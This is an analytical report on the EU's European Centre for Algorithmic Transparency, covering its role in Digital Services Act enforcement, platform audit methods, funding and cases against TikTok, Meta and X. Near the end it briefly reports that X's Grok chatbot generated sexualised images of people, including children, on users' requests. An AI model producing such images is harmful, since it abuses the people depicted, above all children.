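# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency as a model for technical capacity at AI regulators

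## What ECAT is and where it sits in the Commission

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a scientific unit of the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union. It opened in Seville in April 2023 to provide technical support for enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, and works closely with DG CONNECT, the department that runs DSA investigations. Its staff test algorithms, study what companies write about them and advise the investigators, but they cannot open a case or fine a company.

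The Commission built ECAT because a regulator cannot judge a company's account of its own algorithm without people who can test that algorithm. One example is a social network's recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. It runs on the company's machines, changes often, and shows no two users the same output. If the company tells the regulator that the system does not push harmful videos at teenagers, an official with only legal training can ask for more documents, but the company writes those too. Checking the claim takes somebody who can observe the system under controlled conditions and knows enough to notice when its behaviour differs from the company's explanation. Authorities that supervise AI models have much the same problem, and the Commission's 2024 decision creating its AI Office names ECAT as a partner for testing such models.

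### The duties ECAT helps to enforce

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms. These are online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated and that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population.

Article 34 of the act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, requires each of them to assess its systemic risks at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A systemic risk is a society-wide harm arising from the design or use of the service. The act lists four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider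 how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and data practices affect each of these.

Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The many options listed include changing or testing a recommender system. Under Article 37, the company must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor may not have sold the company related non-audit services in the preceding twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to set out what it will change or justify changing nothing.

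The Commission therefore receives a risk assessment that the company wrote, remedies that it chose and an audit that it paid for. The independence rules make the audit more reliable than the self-assessment, but an auditor who could not examine part of the system may leave it out if the report explains why. The parts that are hardest to audit from outside are probably also the ones a regulator most wants to know about, so the Commission needs its own means of examining them.

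The member state where an online service has its main establishment normally enforces the act. For very large platforms, however, the Commission has exclusive powers over the systemic-risk duties and shares powers over the other duties with national authorities, which must leave a case to the Commission once it opens proceedings. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, give two reasons in the version published by the Council of the European Union: a breach by a very large platform can affect users across several countries, and such breaches may be "particularly complex to identify and address". The lawmakers therefore wrote that the Commission should develop expertise at EU level and may draw on expert bodies and "centres of excellence" to do so. Article 64 requires the Commission to develop this expertise.

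Neither the recital nor the article names ECAT. The law required the Commission to acquire expertise, and the Commission itself chose to place that expertise in a research unit in southern Spain. It could presumably enlarge, shrink or move the unit without amending the act.

### From announcement to opening

The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022. By 5 December the trade press had reported the plan for ECAT, and the Law Society of Ireland's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022) said it would be in Seville, with further staff in Brussels and in Ispra, the JRC's site in northern Italy.

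The JRC already had a site in Seville when ECAT was set up, home to AI Watch, its observatory for artificial intelligence. Ten researchers from there were to join ECAT in January 2023, according to Invest in Spain's *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters*, while the JRC advertised for about twenty more people, including data experts, algorithm designers and algorithm auditors. Innovation Origins, a technology news site, also put the planned team at 30. DG CONNECT chose the city, and Mikel Landabaso, who headed the JRC directorate that first housed ECAT, credited the choice to the work of the JRC's Digital Economy Unit. ECAT was therefore located where the researchers already worked, and most of its staff ended up far from the Brussels officials whose cases they support.

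The JRC inaugurated the centre on 18 April 2023, the same day the European Commission published its launch notice, *DSA enforcement* (2023). The Commission designated the first 19 very large platforms that month, and their duties began to apply only four months later.

Expectations were high at the launch. TechCrunch reported that month that officials planned for 30 to 40 staff, had received more than 500 applications and spoke of finding "smoking guns", meaning evidence of wrongdoing that a company could hardly explain away. A Commission statement quoted in IAPP's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023) was more modest. ECAT would analyse the transparency reports and risk assessments that companies submit, and would inspect their systems "whenever required by the Commission". Much of that is desk work on the companies' own documents, and ECAT does not initiate the inspections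 itself.

ECAT is a Commission unit headed by E. Alberto Pena Fernández. By May 2025 it had 37 staff, within the range officials gave at the launch. It has no seats for outside interests. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed academia, civil society and industry among ECAT's members, but that looks like a misreading of the launch notice, which used nearly the same list for the guests at the opening event.

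### Who does what in a case

The act gives all investigative and punitive powers to "the Commission" without dividing them among departments. In practice, DG CONNECT handles cases and ECAT supplies the technical evidence.

DG CONNECT may begin by demanding information, which the act allows even before formal proceedings. Its officials write a request that states the legal basis, purpose and deadline. ECAT can help at this stage, because a badly specified request for data about an algorithm tends to produce a useless answer. The slide presentation *Aportación científica a las políticas europeas* (Pena Fernández, 2025) lists formal information requests among ECAT's contributions to the DSA, but doesn't separate ECAT's part from DG CONNECT's.

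If the suspicion holds up, the Commission opens formal proceedings, which relieves the national authorities of the matter. ECAT then runs technical tests on the algorithm and takes part in inspections, using the Commission's legal powers of access. Its analysts report what the system does. DG CONNECT officials assess whether that behaviour breaks the law and draft the preliminary findings, the formal statement of suspected breaches to which the company may reply. The Commission also sends these findings to the European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, and must take "utmost account" of the Board's views.

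The Commission then decides the case, and ECAT has no vote at any point. The Commission can find a breach and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, close the case by making commitments the company has offered legally binding, or close it because it found no breach.

This sequence rests on something close to a contract between a client and a supplier. In 2023 DG CONNECT and the JRC concluded a service-level agreement and an administrative agreement on risk assessment and algorithmic expertise, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)523* (2024) called "essential" to its supervisory tasks. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) described an agreement with ECAT for "technical and scientific support in investigations and enforcement policies". DG CONNECT signs the agreement and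 pays for it from the yearly supervisory fee on very large platforms, so it has a good deal of say over what ECAT works on.

DG CONNECT also has its own technical staff. A reorganisation completed in June 2023 brought its DSA work into one directorate, Directorate F, with three enforcement units. One supervises the very large platforms, another handles coordination and relations with member states, and the third provides "technological and economic expertise". The department's DSA recruits in both 2024 and 2025 included data scientists and technology specialists, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

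The Commission did not explain in its memorandum how the expertise unit and ECAT share the work. A natural guess is that the people in Directorate F answer the case teams' day-to-day questions, while ECAT runs tests that need weeks of engineering. The division of work matters to anyone judging ECAT from outside, because a finding about an algorithm in a Commission press release may rest on ECAT's tests, Directorate F's analysis, an outside contractor's study or some mixture of them.

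### Enforcement and research in one unit

*About ECAT* (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, 2026) describes two tasks. ECAT gives technical assistance and practical guidance for enforcing the DSA, and it researches the long-run effects of algorithmic systems to inform policy.

For enforcement, the staff inspect and test systems and advise on procedures for getting data to regulators and researchers. They have also helped with secondary legislation, for instance on how to count a platform's users. That count determines whether the heaviest duties apply to the platform. Their research covers bias in recommender systems, the effects of social media on minors, and methods for measuring systemic risks. They also run an academic programme. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (2026), the call for the third of its yearly workshops, invited work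 on how generative AI is changing platforms and described engagement with researchers as "core to our mission".

A regulator could have separated these tasks by placing engineers in the enforcement department and giving research grants to universities. The best reason for keeping them together is probably recruitment. People who can analyse a recommender system can earn more at the companies that build them, but a public body can offer the freedom to publish and a place in a scientific community. The 500 applications suggest that this offer had some appeal. But DG CONNECT has recruited data scientists without a research institute attached, so combining the tasks may affect what kind of specialist the Commission attracts more than whether it can hire at all.

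A company that receives preliminary findings will attack the method behind them, and a method is easier to defend if other scientists have already reviewed it. Pena Fernández counted 68 peer-reviewed publications from the unit by May 2025, with 558 citations. This record makes it harder to dismiss the testers as amateurs, though it doesn't prove that the test in any particular case was sound.

Continuity also matters because some of the harms named in the DSA build up over years, while individual cases open and close. Pena Fernández cited a JRC study which found that 96% of 15-year-olds in the EU used social networks in 2022, and that 37% spent more than three hours a day on them. Such figures give investigators a baseline when a platform describes its effect on minors as negligible, although they don't show whether a particular company broke the law. A team that worked only from case to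 case would have little time to assemble them.

But research and casework compete for staff time. In 2025 ECAT's 37 staff were supporting the DSA, advising on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, writing papers and organising events. Because cases have deadlines and papers usually do not, research is likely to give way in a busy year, unless researchers protect their time and the case team waits. ECAT seems to have tried to limit this conflict by giving people defined roles. In early 2024 it advertised for an AI specialist to join "the team working on DSA compliance investigations", and for a lead software engineer in the team that monitors platforms' compliance.

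The act limits how much ECAT's enforcement work and research can benefit each other. Article 40 allows the Commission to use the data it obtains from platforms for supervision only to monitor and assess compliance, so an ECAT scientist who sees a company's internal data during a case cannot use it for a journal article. Staff can apply skills and test methods learned in one task to the other, but the restriction on the most valuable data weakens the argument that enforcement enriches the research.

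Distance is another drawback. Investigators change their theory of a case as documents arrive, and a tester who learns of the change late may spend a month measuring the wrong thing. The ECAT staff in Brussels reduce this problem, and the expertise unit inside Directorate F presumably does too. The existence of that unit suggests that the Commission did not want to depend on Seville for everything.

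The hardest objection to answer is that ECAT is not independent of the Commission. Pena Fernández presented the JRC as a source of independent, evidence-based knowledge, which is fair with regard to the platforms, since the law compels them to pay the supervisory fee and they cannot switch supervisors as an audit client can switch firms. But the Commission investigates the company, supplies the expert evidence against it and decides the case, and the Court of Justice can review the outcome only afterwards. People who want stricter enforcement should also worry, because if the Commission dropped a case for political reasons, the DSA would give ECAT no right to publish its test results or continue alone. Article 72 allows the Commission to appoint independent external experts and auditors to assist its monitoring, but the Commission chooses them too.

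## How ECAT examines a platform's algorithms

An examination has to start from a question that a test could answer. "Does this app harm teenagers?" is too broad, but an analyst could ask whether accounts that spend longer on dieting videos receive more harmful videos than accounts that don't. The analyst can then work out what evidence would answer that question, and whether the Commission must demand it from the company or can gather it from outside.

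In its public account of its work, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency doesn't describe how it carries out inspections and tests. The fullest public guide is probably *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela et al., 2025), a literature review by researchers who worked at the JRC. They gathered 300 studies and selected 40 for full reading. Some of these uncovered a risk nobody had noticed, often because a user or journalist came across it. Others varied one input at a time to see how a system responds, examined how an interface steers people, or measured how much an algorithm adds to a known risk.

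The review gives the researchers' own views and is not an ECAT manual. It notes that most, if not all, of this literature assumes the tester has no access to the company's internal systems. The Commission can get that access, but ECAT has few published examples to follow when using it.

### The legal routes to information

The DSA gives the Commission, and through it ECAT, five main ways to get information. The descriptions here are based on the text published by the Council of the European Union.

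| Article | What it yields | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 40: data access | Data needed to check compliance; explanations of how algorithms work and how the company tests them | The Commission and the national regulator where the company has its main establishment; approved researchers can get data, but only to study systemic risks |
| 67: information requests | Answers from the company, its auditors or others likely to know about a suspected breach | The Commission |
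| 68: interviews | Recorded statements from anyone who consents | The Commission, sometimes with national officials |
| 69: inspections | Entry to premises, copies of records, access to IT systems and algorithms, answers from staff | Commission officials and people they authorise, including outside experts |
| 72: monitoring | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations; an order to keep documents | The Commission, with outside experts if it appoints them |

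Some of these powers are much stronger than others. A company can ignore a simple information request without risking a fine, but the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for a false or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for missing the deadline. Anyone may refuse an interview, so interviews are probably most useful with former employees who want to talk.

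A company must submit to an inspection that the Commission has ordered by decision. If the company resists, the member state must help carry out the inspection, using police where national law allows. A national judge may check that the decision is genuine and that the force is not excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

ECAT may see material that a university team would not. A company can ask the national regulator to amend a researcher's data request if it believes disclosure would endanger trade secrets or security. Article 40 sets out no such procedure for the Commission's own requests, although the Commission must take "due account" of trade secrets.

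### Reading the company's reports

The easiest method is to read the yearly risk assessment and the audit report. A company may remove confidential passages from the published versions, but it must send the complete ones to the Commission. It must also keep the documents supporting its risk assessment for at least three years. If a company claims in its assessment that its recommender system does not push dieting content, an analyst can ask for the test behind the claim and check which users it covered. An analyst can discover this way that a company never looked for a problem, but can't confirm from the documents alone that a reassuring result is true.

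In *Towards transparent recommender systems*, the think tank ISD criticised companies for saying too little in these assessments about the risks of their recommender systems. It also found that auditors defined a system's "main parameters" differently, which makes their reports hard to compare.

The most detailed evidence on the private audits is similarly discouraging. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four reports from the first round, about 180 pages in all. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. The paper compares how the auditors checked three duties: giving users control over recommendations, not profiling minors for advertising, and not using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, to target advertisements.

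To audit user control at YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing a setting. It concluded that the setting influenced recommendations but did not report how much. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the control existed and that users could easily reach it. EY thus tested the same duty differently at different clients, while its Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical. KPMG wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence to determine whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the period.

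The checks on minors were no more consistent. The law bans profiling-based advertising when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. For Meta's services, EY interpreted this as referring to the user's stated age. For YouTube, EY reported that the company distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but published neither a method nor an error rate. KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because the Commission was already investigating it.

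Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their checks, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. If that pattern is general, a regulator who trusted the audit opinions would reward the less candid auditors. Before these audit reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms might dilute the more ambitious methods researchers had developed.

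This is a good argument for public testing capacity. A public team can apply one test to several platforms, and the company doesn't choose the tester. But Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain more technical work. The Commission can read those annexes and question the audit firms under Article 67. The study didn't examine ECAT, so it provides no evidence that ECAT's tests are any better. The researchers also recommend simulated-user audits, a method they work on themselves.

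### Testing with simulated users

In a simulated-user audit, scripted accounts imitate particular kinds of user and record what the service shows them. The tester changes one thing, such as stated age or watch time, and holds the rest constant. Testers can do this without the company's cooperation, and they can catch false explanations of why content was recommended. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything.

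In an invented example, analysts create 40 accounts on a video app, all with the same stated age and country. They pick 20 at random and linger on dieting videos only when using those. The app shows each account 500 videos, and people who don't know which account a video came from mark the harmful ones. Harmful videos make up 12% of the feeds in the dieting group and 3% in the other.

The analysts can trust that gap more if the accounts within each group have similar results. Suppose the harmful share has a standard deviation of 6 points across the accounts in each group. The standard error of the gap is then √(6²/20 + 6²/20), or about 1.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 13 points. The app very probably treats the two groups differently, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

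Videos in the same feed are not independent, because an account that lingers on one harmful video is likely to get more of them. Treating the 10,000 videos in each group as independent would give a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/10,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/10,000), or about 0.4 points, which is far too small. For the same reason, recording 5,000 videos per account would barely reduce the actual standard error, whereas running 80 accounts per group instead of 20 would halve it.

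Even the 1.9 is a rough figure. No account can see less than 0% harmful content, so an average of 3% with a standard deviation of 6 points means most accounts in the second group saw very little and a few saw a lot. The company's lawyers will look into those few accounts, so an analyst should do so first.

Because the analysts assigned the accounts at random, they can say that the scripted behaviour caused the gap, but they can't yet say why. The second group lingered on no dieting videos. If it lingered on no other videos either, the app may show more extreme material to any account that lingers, whatever the topic. The analysts could test this with a third group that lingers on football videos. They also can't tell from the result whether engineers gave dieting content extra weight or the system just matches videos to watch time.

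The test proves even less about real users. Teenagers search, follow friends, get bored and press "not interested", and the test doesn't show how many of them behave like the script or whether the videos harmed anyone. Panigutti and colleagues also note that real behaviour is hard to imitate accurately, and that platforms' terms of service often limit the use of automated accounts. The Commission's general power under Article 72 to take "the necessary actions" to monitor compliance presumably covers such tests anyway, though the article doesn't mention scripted accounts.

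The figures also depend on what counts as harmful. A newsletter from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2024) reported on a study, apparently by outside researchers, in which 61.5% of the videos recommended to test accounts on YouTube Shorts were "toxic", compared with 34.7% on TikTok. "Toxic" covered misogynist, anti-feminist, far-right and conspiracy content, and a company facing such a figure would first dispute those categories.

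Audit results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits of the platform and found that they reproduced poorly and that their findings held only for a short time. This is a problem for enforcement, because the app may have changed long before the Commission decides a case. A tester can preserve the evidence for one period by keeping the recordings and the exact script, and can repeat the test before the decision. If the result has changed by then, the company may argue that it has fixed the problem, but a fix doesn't cancel an earlier breach.

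### Using the company's data and systems

Company data can fill a gap left by scripted accounts by showing what real users see. With teenagers' viewing records, an analyst could count how many received feeds like those in the invented example, and for how long. Records alone are weak evidence that the recommender system caused the pattern, since a teenager whose feed has many dieting videos may have searched for them. The company's own experiments are better evidence of cause. If the company had randomly assigned users to two versions of the system, an analyst could measure the effect of the change by comparing the two groups.

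Examining a platform's algorithms is difficult because the company prepares the data. Panigutti and colleagues warn that when researchers collect data through a company's own programming interface, the company controls what they can get and may supply only aggregate figures that are too coarse for studying systemic risks. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right?* that a sample taken after moderation leaves out everything the moderators have removed. It shows roughly what users see, but not how much illegal or harmful material people upload. Investigators need samples from both before and after moderation to judge how well it works.

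Testers can ask users to donate their own records as a partial check. Panigutti and colleagues consider these data authentic but warn that volunteers may not resemble other users and that testers must protect the volunteers' privacy.

Inspectors can use internal documents and systems to learn what a company was trying to achieve and what it knew. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released in 2021 indicated that the company's system promoted inflammatory posts more heavily, which outsiders would have struggled to prove. Inspectors can also look for the goals that engineers set for a recommender system and the results of unpublished experiments.

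Reading a recommender system's code may not reveal what the system does, because it learns from user behaviour. The code may contain no rule about dieting even if the system reliably sends dieting videos to certain teenagers. An inspection also captures the system at only one moment, and inspectors have to know what to ask for. A simulated-user audit beforehand can help them decide, because an unexplained difference between two groups of accounts gives them something specific to trace through the company's records.

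### ECAT's published research

ECAT's best-known study, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), addresses the risk of recommending videos a user doesn't want. It presents a filter that limits these videos and works with any recommender system. Giovanni De Toni, a visiting scientist at ECAT, wrote the paper with three JRC researchers, and it won the best paper award at RecSys, the leading conference on recommender systems. De Toni's institute, in the Augmented Intelligence Center's *Brand new award MobS unit*, called the filter the first method that can demonstrably limit unwanted videos using simple yes-or-no feedback.

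The filter uses a statistical technique called conformal risk control. The analyst sets a ceiling, say 5% unwanted videos, and tests increasingly strict filters on a sample of users. The analyst chooses the first filter that keeps the average unwanted share, plus a small allowance for sample size, below the ceiling. The expected share for a new user from the same population is then also below the ceiling. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *ECAT scientists win Best Paper Award at RecSys 2025 in Prague* (2025), the team tested the method on a large dataset from a video platform and found that it reduced unwanted content without making recommendations less accurate.

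That could matter in a case because Article 35 requires "reasonable" measures against risk, and a company that claims it can't filter recommendations without ruining them would have to explain why this method fails on its service. But results on a dataset may not hold on a live platform, and the technique controls an average, so a minority of users could still see far more than 5%. It also filters unwanted content, and some users may want harmful content, such as a teenager with an eating disorder who seeks out the videos that worry a regulator.

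At the same conference, ECAT researcher Erasmo Purificato presented a plan to link the sounds and images in YouTube videos to children's engagement. He and his colleagues also taught a four-hour tutorial on drafting requests for platform data, with a contribution from a DG CONNECT official. ECAT's recent news mostly covers research, workshops and conferences, and includes no published audit of a named platform.

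## Staff, money and enforcement results since 2023

Without published audits, outsiders have to judge ECAT by what the Commission spends on it and how the Commission's cases turn out. Both measures are indirect, because DG CONNECT buys expertise from several suppliers and can win a case without anyone testing an algorithm.

### The supervisory fee

Article 43 of the DSA makes very large platforms pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates the next year's supervision costs and divides them among the companies, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the preceding year, so a company that made no profit pays nothing. The Commission collected the first fees at the end of 2023. The EU budget paid for everything before then, including the first agreements with the JRC.

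Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and in September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the decisions that had set them. The court held that the Commission should have put its method for counting users in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block, rather than in the individual fee decisions. It kept the annulled decisions in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the error.

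Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, when the European Commission listed eleven pending fee cases. Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had also sued by then. The lawsuits have not interrupted the funding, since every company paid its 2025 fee on time. They probably won't in the future, because the court faulted the procedure but did not reject the principle of charging platforms.

### What the Commission spends on ECAT

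The Commission reports each year what it spent supervising very large platforms. The staff column in the table shows the average over the period in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person working full time for a year.

| Period | Total cost | Agreements with the JRC or ECAT | Supervision staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to December 2023 | €26.14 million | €15.03 million (JRC) | about 36 FTE |
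| 2024 | €45.75 million | €7 million (ECAT) | about 81 FTE |
| 2025 | €42.56 million | €1 million (ECAT) | about 138 FTE |

The first figure for ECAT's share of the budget, more than half, is not directly comparable with the later figure of about 2%. The first covers two agreements, on risk assessment as well as algorithmic expertise, and the European Commission did not specify how much of the money went to ECAT. The later figures are for ECAT alone, and they show a fall from €7 million to €1 million in a single year, which the Commission did not explain.

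The Commission's staff costs suggest that the fall reflects accounting more than a change in the unit's size. In 2025 a contract agent, the cheaper of the Commission's two main kinds of employee, cost it about €127,000 a year on average, and an official about €238,000. At those rates €1 million pays for eight contract agents or four officials. ECAT's head counted 37 staff in May 2025, so that sum cannot have covered most of them. At the slightly lower rates of 2024, €7 million would have paid for 60 contract agents or 32 officials, roughly enough for the whole unit. The JRC may have covered the remaining 2025 salaries from its own budget, or the 2024 payment may have been for more than one year's work.

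DG CONNECT may have started to get expertise from sources other than ECAT. In 2025 it paid the EU's intellectual property office €5 million for advice on counterfeits and similar risks. It also spent €3.54 million on nine outside contracts, whose subjects included ECAT's speciality, the transparency of recommender systems. DG CONNECT's spending on its own supervision staff rose from €12.58 million to €21.15 million. But outside contractors did not simply replace ECAT, because the European Commission had spent far more on them in 2024, when ten contracts cost €13.91 million.

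The European Commission's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 don't give a budget or headcount for ECAT. Its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2025) forecasts 270 full-time-equivalent staff and a total charge of €54.8 million for 2026. That includes €2.76 million for "supervisory capacity building", the heading under which the Commission had reported ECAT's €1 million. If ECAT's money still comes from that heading, it can't return to €7 million in 2026. The next edition (2026) raises the heading to €5.5 million for 2027. However, the Commission can move money between headings during the year.

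Both forecasts show how far the Commission is behind its hiring plans. It wants 270 FTE in 2026 and again in 2027, about twice the 2025 average. It spent 35% less on supervision staff than planned in 2024 and 28% less in 2025, both times because people joined later than expected. Money was not the obstacle in 2025, when the Commission ended the year with €15.65 million unspent. It must deduct that surplus from what it charges the companies for 2027, which lowers the total from €58.5 million to €42.9 million.

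The FTE figures probably exclude ECAT's own staff, since the Commission books its agreement with ECAT separately from staff costs, but they do cover the teams that use ECAT's work. Of the 102 FTE that the Commission added between the first period and 2025, 84 were contract agents, who usually have fixed-term contracts. If many of them leave when those contracts end, DG CONNECT will keep losing people who have learned how to use technical findings in a case.

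### Cases that needed little testing

The number of cases is uncertain. The European Commission counted ten formal proceedings opened by the end of 2024. A year later it reported four more in 2025 and a total of 19, which is five more than those figures add up to. The later total may count separate branches of one investigation, but the Commission did not explain the difference.

The best-known result is the €120 million fine the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, the first under the DSA. X had sold its blue checkmark, once a sign of a verified identity, to anyone who paid. It had also kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. An investigator can establish most of this by buying a checkmark, searching the archive and reading the terms of service. ECAT may well have helped, particularly with the archive and data access,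 but the Commission could probably have won this case without a unit that tests recommender systems.

Much the same goes for the cases that ended in binding commitments:

- In August 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw for good a scheme in its TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. The scheme's design was plain to anyone who used the app, and the main question was why TikTok had launched it without first assessing the risks.
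- In June 2025 AliExpress made commitments on illegal products, tracing its traders and explaining its recommendations. Checking whether a shop's filters catch illegal products does take some testing, so ECAT could have had a larger role here.
- In December 2025 TikTok settled the part of its case about advertising transparency, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.
- In November 2026 Meta promised Facebook and Instagram users easier ways to report illegal content and to contest moderation decisions. It has four months to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

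On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, and it published a list of its evidence. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites public evidence, Meta's answers to information requests, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It mentions neither ECAT nor any test. Someone had to work out that millions of scam advertisements had been displayed billions of times in the EU, but it could have been an analyst at ECAT, in DG CONNECT or at a contractor.

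### Cases about recommender systems

Cases about recommender systems are a better test of ECAT because they require the Commission to show what an algorithm does to users. The Commission has issued several sets of preliminary findings in such cases in 2026 but doesn't appear to have reached a final decision in any of them.

In February the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its "highly personalised recommender system" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported similar findings about Instagram and Facebook in July. These cases are only partly about algorithms, because any user can see that a feed scrolls endlessly, and the evidence that this harms people comes largely from psychology.

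In its findings of 6 November 2026, the Commission looked more closely at the algorithm and accused TikTok of leading users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials told journalists that they had deliberately chosen videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because they argued that repetition causes the harm. They had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and had reviewed about 20,000 videos with mental health specialists and people who understand how such systems are designed. One official said they had not needed "access to the exact algorithm".

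The case has two parts, which require different skills. The first is that TikTok assessed the risk badly, which a careful reader can show from the company's own documents. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) does some of this using TikTok's published risk assessment for 2025. TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium, and supported the rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But those figures can't show whether its main safeguard works, because that safeguard, which TikTok calls dispersion, is meant to break up runs of videos that its rules allow.

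The Commission also found that TikTok's safeguards fail, a finding that required measurement. It found that dispersion does not vary the feed enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Investigators could have learned this from scripted accounts that press the button and record what follows, or from TikTok's records of real users.

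It is hard to judge how good the measurements were. Martin's article doesn't give the number of accounts or users behind the 20,000 videos. In the invented dieting example, 40 accounts would also have collected 20,000 videos, and the number of accounts mattered much more than the number of videos. Officials told journalists that they were keeping their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them. But TikTok has a right to examine the investigation file, so it may learn more about the methods than independent scientists, who could have checked them. The company has already called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

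ECAT probably had a substantial part in this case, but the evidence is circumstantial. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building "amongst the world's most advanced investigatory infrastructures". They would therefore have started in spring 2024, a year after ECAT opened and shortly after it advertised for a lead software engineer to help monitor platforms' compliance. The Commission also set ECAT up to test recommender systems like the one in this case. However, neither Martin's article nor the European Commission's short official notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, names ECAT. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), a news site's summary of the full press release, mentions support from the Irish regulator but not from ECAT, though a summary may leave things out. DG CONNECT also had its own data scientists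 and had paid contractors for compliance monitoring in 2024.

The cost reports name ECAT, but the Commission does not link the payments to particular cases. It could do so by stating in each decision which unit carried out the technical work, which would not reveal any test method.

Officials told journalists that the investigation had directly inspired a provision in the proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026. The provision would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals, such as watch time, when recommending content to children.

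X's recommender systems are another test, with fewer results so far. The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023. In January 2026 it extended that investigation to X's recommender systems and opened proceedings over Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok produced and X spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

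### Is enforcement too slow?

Vergnolle's article appeared in December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok proceedings opened, when the investigation was apparently still running. She asks what the public can expect of the DSA in more contested areas if regulators can't enforce it meaningfully in a case about child abuse images. Her complaint is strong because nobody needs to weigh free expression against such images or wait for research on whether they do harm.

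The Commission can reply that it was short of staff, that companies have rights of defence and that the law is new. The staff shortage was real but is only a partial excuse. DG CONNECT had 29 people on DSA enforcement in March 2023 and 69 by that December, so its first cases began with a very small team. But the Commission later fell short of its own staffing plans, in years when the platforms were paying for the posts.

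The second reply is stronger. The Commission has to give the company time to answer preliminary findings and consult the national regulators. The fee judgments show what can happen if it gets the legal form wrong. In the X case, the Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024, seven months after opening proceedings, and took another 17 months to reach the fine. Most of the delay came after the investigators had set out their evidence, so faster testing in Seville would have done little to shorten it.

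The novelty of the law matters most for recommender systems. Officials described the November findings as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations and, to their knowledge, the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. They had no earlier case to copy and had to build the testing tools during the investigation. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, so the preliminary findings took 33 months. Some of that time presumably went into work that won't need repeating, and the next platform should take less time if the Commission can reuse the tools. Officials said they were already "looking more widely beyond TikTok".

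If the TikTok case takes as long after its preliminary findings as the X case did, a decision will come in spring 2028. The test results behind the November findings will probably be out of date by then.

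## ECAT as a model for the AI Office and other AI regulators

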